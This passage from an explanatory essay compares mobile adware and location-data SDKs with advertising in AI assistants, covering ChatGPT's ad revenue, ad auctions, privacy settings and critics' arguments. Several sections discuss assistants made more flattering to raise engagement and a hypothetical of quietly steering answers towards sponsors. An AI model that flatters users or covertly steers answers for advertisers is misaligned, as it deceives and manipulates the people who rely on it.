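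In other apps the SDK collected phone numbers, email addresses and, where the app had permission, precise location. In a weather app it uploaded whatever the user had copied to the clipboard, which could include passwords. AppCensus confirmed that 11 apps were sending data to the company. Four of them, including Al Quran Mp3 and a weather widget, also appear in The Markup's sample from X-Mode under the same or nearly the same names, so some developers probably sold data to more than one buyer.

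It is still unclear who received the data. The developer of one prayer app said Measurement Systems had told it that the customers were internet providers, financial firms and energy companies. Corporate records link Measurement Systems to a Virginia contractor that does intelligence work for US national security agencies. Measurement Systems wanted data mainly from the Middle East, Central and Eastern Europe and Asia, although brokers usually pay most for data from the US and Western Europe. That would be a strange preference for a business selling to advertisers, but it doesn't prove that a government was the customer. Measurement Systems called the allegations false and said it knew of no connection with US defence contractors.

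### What a small developer gains

Suppose a weather app has 30,000 daily users in the US and earns its developer $2,700 a month from ads. The advertising figure is hypothetical, but the price for location data comes from X-Mode's website.

| Source of income | Calculation | Income per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | Assumed | $2,700 |
| Location data | 30,000 users at 3 cents | $900 |
| Total | | $3,600 |

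Adding the SDK raises the developer's income by a third. Data then provides a quarter of the total, as it did for Stock Trainer.

The developer could instead try to earn the extra $900 by showing more ads. At $2 per thousand views, that would take another 450,000 views a month, or one more ad per user every two days. Extra ads can drive users away, but few users would notice a location SDK, so the developer has less reason to avoid adding one.

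Data sales bring in little for an app with few users. With 1,000 daily users, the same developer would earn $30 a month from X-Mode. But adding an SDK takes little work. Apptopia promises in *Make Your US Android Users Pay You* that installing its SDK takes less than four hours. It buys data about app use rather than location, and offers up to 25 cents a month per active US user. If three-quarters of the weather app's 30,000 users agreed and Apptopia paid its top rate for each of them, the developer would earn $5,625 a month. That rate is a marketing offer based on what Apptopia's top partners earn, so most developers would presumably get less.

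### Why developers may not know where the data goes

A developer who adds an ad SDK to show ads may not realise that it also collects location. Reading the documentation doesn't always help, as BidMachine's error shows. Measurement Systems encrypted the text inside its SDK, which made the code harder to inspect. AppCensus also saw the company's server send instructions that may have controlled what each phone collected. If so, the SDK could have behaved differently in a developer's tests than it later did on users' phones.

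Developers who sold data to X-Mode knew it was collecting users' locations, but several told Cox they didn't know that military contractors were buying the data. One, Nicolas Dedouche of Mobzapp, said X-Mode would have had to mention this clearly. X-Mode had named two contractors in a list of partners on its website, and another developer admitted missing them. X-Mode gave developers a dashboard that showed how many users they had and how much they were earning.

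This division of knowledge lets each company treat users' consent as another company's responsibility. X-Mode's contracts required developers to obtain consent, and X-Mode gave them sample wording for the notices. The FTC alleged that this wording didn't mention that X-Mode sold data to government contractors, and that X-Mode kept using data from apps whose notices it knew were inadequate. BidMachine likewise told EFF that app publishers are responsible for permissions and consent. Users may not know that an app contains another company's code.

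Developers still had a choice once they found out. Saluja dropped X-Mode, giving up a quarter of Stock Trainer's revenue, because the app didn't need its users' locations. The developer of Global Storms, a hurricane tracker, told Cox that the company was comfortable with how X-Mode used the data.

### Adware and lawful apps in the same trade

An app that shows its ads openly, does what it promises and sells location data with users' consent is not adware. The trade in location data is legal in the US, according to The Markup's *Who Is Policing the Location Data Industry* (2022), but an app that sells the data can still break Google's rules. A Google spokesman told The Markup that the Play store bans apps from selling sensitive personal data.

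Google's *Mobile Unwanted Software (MUwS)* lists data collection without consent separately from disruptive ads and ad fraud, so an app that secretly uploads the clipboard counts as unwanted software even if it never shows an ad. Serge Egelman, one of the researchers who exposed Measurement Systems, went further and called its SDK malware, although the apps that carried it included prayer timetable and weather apps that worked.

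Harmful apps can sell data through the same kinds of companies that lawful apps use. Gibson and colleagues studied 6,432 samples of stalkerware, which people use to secretly monitor a partner, and found signs of more than 20 libraries that collect data for sale. They could not tell how much the makers of these apps earned from the data.

Some apps are hard to classify because they need the same data that they share with advertising companies. The speedometer app that EFF tested needs the phone's location to calculate speed, and people grant permission for that reason. The app then sends their precise coordinates to an advertising company without showing a notice or listing location among the data it may share.

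## How AI assistants earn money from attention

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by early December the ads were reportedly earning $3 billion a year at their current rate. That rate was measured just after one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the usual rate is probably lower. Google and Microsoft also show ads next to AI answers, while Meta uses what people tell its assistant to help choose the ads they see in its other apps.

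### ChatGPT's first ten months of ads

OpenAI was somewhat reluctant to adopt advertising. heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* reports that in October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still said he personally disliked ads. In early December 2025 Altman declared a "red alert" over growing competition, and OpenAI planned to postpone side projects, including its work on advertising. The next month it announced that it would test ads, probably because it was losing billions of dollars.

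OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began in the US on 9 February. Logged-in adults saw ads on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive plans had no ads. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI said it would always offer a plan without ads but did not rule out ads on other paid tiers.

At first advertisers bought space through OpenAI's sales staff, agencies or partners. In May the company opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool that small businesses can use. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports that advertisers could by then pay per thousand views or per click. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that most campaigns now use per-click pricing or bidding aimed at a particular outcome, such as a purchase. OpenAI had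 also introduced tools that track what people do on an advertiser's website after they click.

ChatGPT ads were available in more than 40 countries by the end of August. In October, OpenAI said they were available in 83 countries and that it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

Most of the published income figures are annualised run rates, which scale recent revenue up to twelve months. Dividing them by 365 gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's daily revenue at the time.

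| When | Annualised run rate | Income per day |
|---|---|---|
| Within two months of launch | $100 million | $270,000 |
| 31 August | $1 billion | $2.7 million |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion | $5.5 million |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | $8.2 million |

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the last two figures at an industry event, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu gives the same numbers in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI is stuck on growth"). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, points out that a run rate can be based on a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its own. If Friar's figure is based on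 a few days around Cyber Monday, it is a poor predictor of what the ads will earn in January, and the $2 billion rate is a safer estimate for an ordinary week.

OpenAI's actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much lower than $3 billion. If revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table and stayed at the Cyber Monday rate through December, the year's total would be about $0.9 billion. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion. The business has grown very quickly but still seems to be well behind that forecast.

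Ads are also a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, so ads contributed around 6% even at their holiday peak. Huxiu puts the number of paying ChatGPT users at more than 100 million. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, which gives it a strong reason to look for more revenue.

It is harder to tell whether advertisers are getting their money's worth. OpenAI cites an online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads over 28 days. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, it made 90 cents for each dollar spent on ads. OpenAI also chose this example, so it may not be typical. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results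 from ChatGPT ads.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's main promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The company labels every ad as sponsored and places it apart from the answer. According to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT by default can't see the ads a user sees, which should make it harder for an ad to affect the conversation.

The company also says that advertisers cannot see anyone's chats, chat history, personal details or memories, which are facts about a user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views or clicks.

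The rules of the February test barred ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. OpenAI also excluded anyone who said they were under 18 or who it predicted was under 18. It predicts age by analysing the behaviour of users, including adults, such as when they usually use ChatGPT and what they generally talk about.

Some of these promises are firmer than others. In the February post, OpenAI lists independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users as things that "will always remain true". The ban on ads near health or politics isn't on that list, and OpenAI introduced it as a rule for the test, saying it would expand "as safeguards mature".

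In January OpenAI also said that it would not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. The February post does not repeat this. The promise matters because longer conversations create more opportunities to show ads, just as opening a torch app more often does. It is difficult for outsiders to check, because a change that makes ChatGPT more useful may also lead people to spend more time with it.

In March OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users were dismissing them. It gave no figures and did not define the metrics. People who dislike an ad may ignore it instead of dismissing it, so a low dismissal rate is weak evidence that they are happy to see it.

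### How a conversation leads to an ad

Suppose someone on the free tier asks ChatGPT for a week of cheap dinners and then mentions that they have no oven. OpenAI's own example of an ad that might follow a request for recipes is one for meal kits. The process works roughly like this:

1. A language model that OpenAI built for advertising interprets what the user wants, taking several messages into account. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes this step.
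2. Depending on the user's country and settings, the system may also consider past chats, memories and the ads the user has previously clicked or hidden. It uses general location and language as well, according to Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), which cites OpenAI's help pages.
3. The system runs an auction among the ads that fit.
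4. OpenAI's servers send the winning ad to the user's device along with the answer. The ad carries encrypted codes that identify it.
5. If the user clicks and goes to the advertiser's website, tracking code there tells OpenAI which products they looked at. The encrypted codes let OpenAI connect that visit to the ad.

Feedbagel's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* describes the last two steps, summarising an analysis of traffic from consenting participants' phones.

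In February OpenAI said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. By May its documentation described an auction that weighs both relevance and price. In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a meal-kit company bids $2 a click and scores 0.9, while a supermarket bids $3 and scores 0.5, the meal-kit company wins by 1.8 to 1.5. It pays about $1.67, just enough to beat the supermarket, which could have won by bidding more than $3.60. OpenAI's formula may differ, though Qiu and Mei report that relevance matters most.

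OpenAI acts as both the ad network and the app maker for ads in ChatGPT. It runs the ad auction itself, so it doesn't need to send a user's details to thousands of bidders, and the data can leak from fewer places. No separate developer can collect money for fake clicks. However, advertisers depend on OpenAI to count the views and clicks it charges them for. They can at least compare its click counts with the number of visitors who arrive at their websites.

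The tracking code in step 5 is usually called a pixel. i-SCOOP's *How ChatGPT decides which ads you see* claims that the pixel shows advertisers exactly what someone did after clicking, which seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that advertisers receive only totals. The two claims may refer to different things. A shop can already see what visitors do on its own website, and the pixel lets OpenAI see it too. OpenAI can then know both what someone asked ChatGPT about and which products they went on to view, and can use the product views to improve how it chooses ads.

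An advertiser can also learn about a user's chat from a click, without seeing the chat itself. If a shop's ad appears only in conversations about newborns, anyone who arrives through that ad has probably been asking about newborns. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting, which should limit this. It has also added "custom audiences", which on other ad platforms usually means groups such as an advertiser's existing customers.

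### Default settings and the cost of opting out

According to Intelligibberish, an anonymous site critical of OpenAI, ChatGPT personalises ads unless the user turns this off. Search Engine Land had read an early preview of the settings as suggesting that personalisation would be opt-in. OpenAI says in its August post that the use of a person's wider ChatGPT history depends on their country and settings, which is consistent with both accounts.

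With personalisation turned off, ads still appear, but they are limited to the subject of the current conversation. A separate switch controls whether ads can use past chats and memory. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that this switch was unavailable on an account with memory disabled. If ads can draw on past chats, someone who planned a wedding in March and asks for a soup recipe in June might see an ad for honeymoons, whereas with personalisation off the ad would have to relate to soup.

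People who don't want ads can pay for Plus or Pro, or stay on the free tier and accept fewer messages a day and no access to tools such as image generation. OpenAI describes the second option only for the free tier, so Go subscribers who want to avoid ads apparently have to upgrade or cancel. Temporary Chats, a separate mode of ChatGPT, also have no ads.

A user who accepts fewer messages to avoid ads is giving up use of the assistant instead of attention. Few ad-funded Android apps make the exchange so explicit. The user of a torch app, for example, rarely learns how much of the app the ads fund.

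OpenAI also shares some data to advertise its own products. To find out whether someone who saw an Instagram ad for one of them later signed up, it can send its marketing partners the person's cookie ID, internet address, or a hashed version of their email address or phone number. A hash is a string of letters and numbers calculated from the original. The same email address always produces the same string, so two companies that both hold the address can match their records without sending each other the address itself. OpenAI acknowledges that some US state privacy laws class this sharing as targeted advertising, and it lets users opt out.

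WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* checked two free accounts and found this sharing switched on in both. Two accounts are a very small sample, but the result is consistent with OpenAI making sharing the default. The shared data is much less revealing than a conversation. But a hashed email address, like a handset's permanent number, is hard to reset, and deleting ad history in ChatGPT doesn't change it.

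### How other companies use ads

Qiu and Mei compared what the main companies had published about advertising in their AI products as of May 2026.

| Product | Ads alongside answers | How conversations affect ads |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, on Free and Go | The current chat, and past chats where enabled |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some markets, within the AI summary | Google's existing search ad signals |
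| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in that session |
| Meta AI | None disclosed | Chats may influence ads across Meta's apps |
| Perplexity | Product listings that advertisers can't pay to join | No paid ads documented |
| Grok | None documented | None documented |

Meta's approach differs most from OpenAI's. Qiu and Mei found no sign that advertisers could pay to appear in Meta AI's answers. But Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see on its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. If someone asks Meta AI how to start running, for example, Meta could show them an ad for running shoes on Instagram the next day.

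Meta can profit from a conversation without placing an ad in it. A user who later sees an ad for shoes may not connect it to their earlier question, whereas an ad under a ChatGPT answer at least appears near the words that prompted it. The companies' incentives also differ slightly, because OpenAI needs people to be in ChatGPT when it shows them an ad, while Meta can gain from even a short conversation if it reveals something advertisers would pay to act on. This is somewhat like the weather app that earns extra money from its users' location, except that Meta can keep the conversation to itself and sell advertisers the chance to reach the person.

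Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Google made existing search and shopping campaigns eligible to run around them, so a business's ad could be shown next to an AI answer without the business buying a new kind of ad. Google does not auction these spaces separately, which makes it hard for outsiders to work out how much money they bring in. Ads inside the summary come closer to mixing advertising with the answer than ads in a box below it. Qiu and Mei found no documented ads in Google's Gemini app, which competes more directly with ChatGPT.

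Microsoft's Copilot introduces its ads with what the company calls an "ad voice", a short explanation of how the ad relates to the conversation. This helps people understand why they are seeing the ad, but it may also make the ad more persuasive by presenting it as a response to what they asked.

Perplexity, an AI search company, shows products and lets people in the US buy them without leaving its service. It says an algorithm ranks the products and advertisers can't pay to be included. OpenAI and Microsoft have built their own checkout systems. An assistant that handles purchases could charge shops for each sale, which would tie its income to what people buy rather than how many ads they see.

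xAI's Grok had no documented ad product, and Anthropic says it will keep Claude free of ads. None of the companies disclosed a way for advertisers to pay for a place in the text of an answer, although researchers have designed auctions that would allow it.

### What ChatGPT earns from each user

On 31 August OpenAI reported an ad run rate of $1 billion and more than 1 billion weekly users, which works out to just under $1 of ad income per weekly user per year. The later estimates below assume that the number of weekly users has stayed at 1 billion.

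| Source of income | Per user or device, per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads, end of August | $1.00 | 0.27 cents |
| ChatGPT ads, before the holiday season | $2.00 | 0.55 cents |
| ChatGPT ads, after Cyber Monday | $3.00 | 0.82 cents |
| HummingBad, 2016 | $0.39 | 0.11 cents |

By this measure, ChatGPT's ads earned two to eight times as much per user as HummingBad earned per phone it controlled. The gap is smaller than one might expect, because a billion people tell OpenAI what they want, while HummingBad's makers mostly installed apps that users hadn't requested.

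The comparison is loose for several reasons. Many of ChatGPT's weekly users never see an ad, because they are under 18, pay for Plus or a higher plan, or live in a country where OpenAI doesn't sell any. If only half of the weekly users saw ads, the August figure would be $2 for each person who did. HummingBad's figure is per phone rather than per person, and it covers only phones that were running its malicious apps. Ten years of inflation also separate the two figures.

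Yingmob, the group behind HummingBad, received what was left of advertisers' spending after others had taken their share. OpenAI runs its own ad network, so it has no outside network to pay, though some of the spending may go to agencies and other partners. OpenAI's figures are run rates, while Yingmob's come from daily volumes and prices.

The difference in scale is much larger. HummingBad earned about $3.9 million a year. ChatGPT's ads would earn that within a day at the rate they had reached before the holidays. At a dollar or two per person, advertising is worthwhile for OpenAI, as it was for Yingmob, only because it reaches so many people.

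OpenAI's plans depend on earning far more from each user. Axios reported that the company had told investors to expect $11 billion from ads in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030. With a billion weekly users, the 2030 figure would mean $100 a year from each, more than 30 times the Cyber Monday rate. Even if the number of users doubled, OpenAI would need $50 a year from each.

Some of that could come from better targeting. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a chatbot can choose ads by what someone wants right now, as a search engine does, or by what it knows about them, as a social network does, and can switch between the two as needed. Qiu and Mei also cite an analysis of 973 shopping websites in which visitors from ChatGPT's unpaid links were more likely to buy than visitors from paid ads on social media. If paid links work nearly as well,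 advertisers should be willing to pay more for each click. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to show more ads, or show ads in conversations where it currently doesn't.

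## The case that assistants will repeat what adware did

OpenAI has told investors to expect far more ad income from ChatGPT, and some critics think that earning it will take up users' attention and reduce their privacy. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who studies privacy, resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans and explained why in *The New York Times* in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic published *Claude is a space to think*, a statement that its assistant Claude will carry no ads. Privacy International, a campaign group, had given a similar warning in *From chatbots to adbots* in November 2024, before ChatGPT had any ads.

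These critics mostly compare assistants with search engines and social networks, whose owners, like OpenAI, are large companies with reputations to protect. They do not predict that ChatGPT will click on ads in hidden windows. Their worry is that an operator paid by advertisers will gradually take more attention and data than users would agree to if they understood the cost. Adware makers did the same, so their record can support parts of the argument too. It has four premises:

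1. An operator that sells ads earns more when people use its assistant more and when it knows more about them.
2. Users cannot easily see what this costs them, so they neither leave nor ask for anything in return.
3. Competitors and investors push operators towards whatever advertisers pay for.
4. Operators write many of the rules that restrain them, and can change those rules.

An operator could repeat what adware did without bad intentions. Like the honest developer of a torch app, it could make a series of small changes that each raise revenue a little.

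### What attention and knowledge are worth

The adware record supports the first premise well. HummingBad's makers earned more with every click and install, and X-Mode paid developers for each user whose location they could supply.

Anthropic relies heavily on this premise. It argues that even ads in a separate box give an operator a reason to keep people talking and bring them back, although the most useful conversation may be short. Ads that influence the answers would create a further conflict. Anthropic says that if a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, but one with ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell.

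An operator also gains from knowing the user. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) explains that ad auctions factor in how ready a person is to buy, and people who ask an assistant for advice often reveal this. Privacy International points out that a single chat log might cover someone's health, work and favourite films, which advertising companies would otherwise have to piece together from many websites. People may also mention their children's names when looking for gift ideas, or ask for help getting through a divorce.

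According to The Star's *A former OpenAI researcher just issued a warning about ChatGPT ads* (2026), Hitzig argues that people confided in ChatGPT because they thought it had no ulterior purpose, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Check Point had a similar worry about Yingmob's harmless apps, which an update could have turned into malware after people had installed them. In both cases, people trust a product before its maker changes how it earns money.

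An assistant can also keep people's attention by making them fond of it. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, argues that advertising rewards operators for fostering emotional dependence, because people attached to an assistant are less likely to switch to another. It also rewards them for making assistants extremely agreeable. Adware offers no evidence for this, since people don't become attached to apps such as torches, so the argument has to rely on social media and on studies of AI companions.

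Hitzig, writing in the week the ads started, also cites reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily users, possibly by making ChatGPT more flattering. If the reports are right, the pressure to increase engagement existed before the ads did. Companies that sell subscriptions also want customers to come back, so removing ads would not end that pressure, though advertising could make it stronger.

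### Costs that users cannot see

Adware makers earn more when phone owners don't notice what their software is doing. This is true of both hidden windows and location SDKs, so the adware record also strongly supports the second premise.

An assistant could hide the cost in its answers. Wu and Bao propose that an answer containing sponsored material should have to meet this condition:

U(answer with ads) ≥ α × U(answer without ads)

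Here U measures how useful an answer is, and α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If α is 0.9, the condition allows advertising to make an answer up to 10% less useful. Wu and Bao intend it as a safeguard, but a user would see only one of the two answers, so they could not tell how much usefulness they had lost. The operator could compare the two, but it would also earn money from the ads.

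Qiu and Mei found no sign of a major operator selling placement in its answers, but they warn that people cannot correct for an influence they cannot perceive. Someone using a search engine can skip a result marked as an ad, but someone whose coding assistant recommends a commercial product may not know that a free alternative would have worked.

Even when ads appear in a separate box, people can't easily see what information was used to choose them. Privacy International complains that a "sponsored" label doesn't tell people which of their data led to the ad. Assistants are also harder for outsiders to investigate than apps. EFF could put a speedometer app on a test phone and watch it send out precise coordinates. An assistant may answer the same question differently each time, and Wu and Bao note that this may make it hard for an investigator to reproduce a bad answer or show that it broke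 a rule.

### When one person's data reveals another's

People may accept too little for their data even when they know exactly what they are giving up. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that when one person shares data with an online platform, they also reveal something about others, who then have less left to protect and less reason to hold out for a good price. Economists call this a data externality.

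Suppose two sisters, Ana and Bea, each value keeping a family illness private at $10, and what either one shares reveals 80% of what a company wants to know about the other. These numbers are invented. If Ana expects Bea to share, she has already lost $8 worth of privacy, so she would accept a little over $2 for her own data. Bea reasons the same way. The company therefore pays about $4 in total for privacy the sisters value at $20. If the data is worth $12 to the company, the deal goes ahead even though the sisters lose about $16 and the company gains only about $8.

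Conversations with assistants seem especially likely to reveal information about people who have not agreed to share it, because users ask for advice about a mother's dementia or a colleague's drinking. The mother and the colleague may never have used an assistant. Early ad libraries that could read a phone's contacts raised a similar problem for the people listed there.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct the low price of data and can leave people worse off. They propose having a mediator handle data sharing between users and platforms. Their theory covers online platforms in general, so how well it fits assistants depends on what operators do with conversations. Users also tell assistants without ads about their mothers and colleagues, and the operators of those assistants could misuse that information too.

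### Pressure from competitors and investors

The third premise rests mainly on the finances of AI companies. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* attributes OpenAI's move into ads to enormous costs, impatient investors and the fact that most people do not pay for a chatbot. Global advertising revenue, by contrast, is more than $1 trillion a year. Hitzig accepts that assistants are expensive to run and that ads are an obvious way to pay for them.

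To compete for advertising money, OpenAI has hired staff from Meta and cut its ad prices, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. If the price of a click falls by half, the company needs twice as many clicks to earn the same amount. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that OpenAI's search feature and web browser also started a race to collect data about what people do online.

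Farooqi and colleagues found a link between paid installs of Android apps and raising investment. The link is only a correlation, but it suggests that investors may reward high usage figures without checking how an app achieved them.

Choi and Jeon (2022), in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets*, explain why free services may be especially likely to favour advertisers. They study design choices that help either users or advertisers while hurting the other group, such as how many ads to show or how much privacy to offer. They find that the platform's bias depends crucially on whether it can charge users.

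For example, suppose a platform could show more ads, which would earn it an extra 30 cents a year per user but annoy each user as much as losing 50 cents. If the platform charged a subscription, users would be willing to pay 50 cents less for it. The platform would lose 20 cents per user, so it would not add the ads. If the service were already free, there would be no price to cut, and the platform would lose money only if users left. If it earned $2 a year from each user, about what ChatGPT's ads were earning before the holiday season, it could lose up to 13% of its users and still earn more than before.

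People are less likely to leave if they have nowhere better to go, and Choi and Jeon conclude that governments should do more to limit the market power of free platforms funded by ads. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition doesn't help, but their paper is about data collection rather than ads. A rival can attract users by showing fewer ads, because people notice ads, but it can less easily attract them by protecting data that their friends and relatives have already given away. Competition may therefore do more to limit the number of ads in assistants than to limit the data their operators collect.

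OpenAI charges some of its users, so Choi and Jeon's theory applies better to ChatGPT's free tier than to its paid tiers. It applies better still to a torch app funded only by ads.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

Hitzig relies most on the fourth premise. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles, which include keeping ads separate from answers, but doubted that later versions would. Her main example is Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and let them vote on policy changes. She argues that Facebook dropped these commitments under pressure from its advertising business. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* also cites Google, whose search ads have become more intrusive over the years.

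Project Liberty's *Ads have entered the AI chat* (2026) describes how Google's founders wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. Google began selling ads two years later. In 2010 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would never sell users' information. It then built an enormous business using that information to target ads. Targeting ads is not the same as selling information, so a company can keep such a promise while doing something many users thought it ruled out. Similarly, OpenAI has promised that advertisers cannot see chats, but it can still use the chats to choose ads.

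In 2024, Privacy International advised readers to take OpenAI's lack of interest in advertising "with a pinch of salt", and ads appeared in ChatGPT less than 15 months later. It also expected the AI search company Perplexity to sell sponsored follow-up questions, but Qiu and Mei found no documented paid ads there in May 2026.

Adware adds little to this premise, because its makers rarely promised restraint. Google set the rules that mattered on Android through its store, and app makers could break them but not change them.

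OpenAI has expanded its advertising since Hitzig wrote. In September, it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an ad chat with an agent that a business sponsors. In October, it was adding visual ads to ChatGPT's image generation, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (2026).

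Neither change clearly breaks OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers. People have to click before they talk to a sponsored agent, which represents the advertiser. These changes support Anthropic's claim that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on it, but they don't show that OpenAI has overridden its own rules, as Hitzig feared. Constantin reports that the safeguards on the new visual ads judge whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable. The drawback is that OpenAI's system has to assess people's emotional state to protect them from ads.

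Hitzig does not think the outcome is inevitable. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes her as writing that the real question is "not ads or no ads" but whether companies can avoid both excluding people and manipulating them. She suggests using profits from some services to subsidise others, or allowing ads under binding agreements with independent oversight. Another option is to give control of users' data to a trust or cooperative legally required to act in their interests, much like the mediator Acemoglu and colleagues propose. The last two options would give the operator less control over the rules.

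### Anthropic's interest in the argument

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains if people distrust assistants that carry ads. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* describes a television campaign with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In response, Altman called the campaign funny but "clearly dishonest".

Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing ads than a company with a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. Its commercial interest doesn't make its reasoning wrong. In its statement, which is milder than its campaign, Anthropic accepts that other companies might reasonably choose differently and that opt-in ads might avoid some of the problems.

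Anthropic could also change its mind. In its statement, the company says it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit its approach. Claude's freedom from ads is therefore another rule a company has set for itself, although Anthropic has no advertising revenue yet that would give it a reason to loosen the rule.

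## The case that an assistant's operator has reason to behave differently

In one of Anthropic's television commercials, a man asks a personal trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, then plugs a brand of insoles and offers a discount code. Altman replied that OpenAI would never run ads like that, writing, "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that." Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints his post in full.

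Altman's argument relied on OpenAI's self-interest rather than its good character. Adware makers earned money by harming people who could do little to punish them, whereas ChatGPT's users can leave, and some of them pay. Altman and others who defend ads in assistants also argue that without ads, far fewer people could use a good assistant.

### Paying for people who don't pay

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published just over three weeks before the first ads appeared, presented them as a way to give more people access with fewer limits. A few days later OpenAI's Sarah Friar told an audience in Davos that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)). Sam Altman said more bluntly that Anthropic sells an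 expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't afford a subscription (Fortune, 2026). The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which profits when technology companies grow, also treats opposition to ads as opposition to broad access.

Only about one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users pays, so the free service matters to a lot of people. But ads bring in far less cash than OpenAI burns, so for now investors probably pay for much more of the free service than advertisers do.

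Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks ads would also make ChatGPT better. Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI*, written in December 2025, argues that relying on subscriptions had left most users with a degraded service. With ads, more people would use ChatGPT more often, and OpenAI could learn from their feedback. Thompson adds that there is no limit to what a company can earn from people who don't pay, since it never has to ask them for a higher price. That is good for OpenAI's investors, but a critic of advertising might see the same lack of a limit as a danger.

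### What a known company can lose

The makers of SlopAds had 224 apps, so losing one did them little harm. An adware maker whose app is removed from the Play store can publish another under a new name. OpenAI can't do the same with ChatGPT, because it can't expect a billion people to follow it to a new name.

A seller who expects to meet the same customer again has a reason to treat them well today. Economists call this repeat dealing. Suppose an operator earns $2 a year in ads from a user it expects to keep for five years, or $10 in total. It could earn $3 a year by quietly steering answers towards sponsors, but the user would leave at the end of any year in which they noticed. If the user is certain to notice in the first year, the operator gets $3 instead of $10. If the chance of noticing is only 10% each year, it gets about $12.30 on average, so steering is more profitable. The two strategies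 earn the same when the yearly chance is about 20%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that repeat dealing protects users only when users are reasonably likely to find out about the problem. A famous company faces more risk than the example suggests, because one journalist or former employee could tell all its users at once.

OpenAI also has other income to protect. Even at the ads' holiday peak, the company would have been better off without them if distrust had cost it more than about 6% of its other revenue. A US subscription to Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month, or $96 a year, which is as much as ads bring in from 48 users at $2 each. This incentive would be much weaker if OpenAI's ad income grew as much as the company has told investors to expect.

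An operator may earn more from each ad by rejecting some ads. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, Han and Dai (2026) designed an auction for ads within an assistant's answer. Each ad must meet a minimum price, which is the value of the unsponsored material divided by the ad's relevance. If that material is worth 60 cents, an ad with a relevance of 0.5 must be worth at least $1.20 a click to its advertiser, and an ad with a relevance of 0.1 must be worth at least $6. In their experiments, this auction earned more per ad than an earlier design without the minimum, and the answers stayed closer to what the assistant would have written without ads. An operator that rejects many ads could still earn less in total, and OpenAI has promised to keep ads out of its answers altogether.

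### Ads that match what someone asked for

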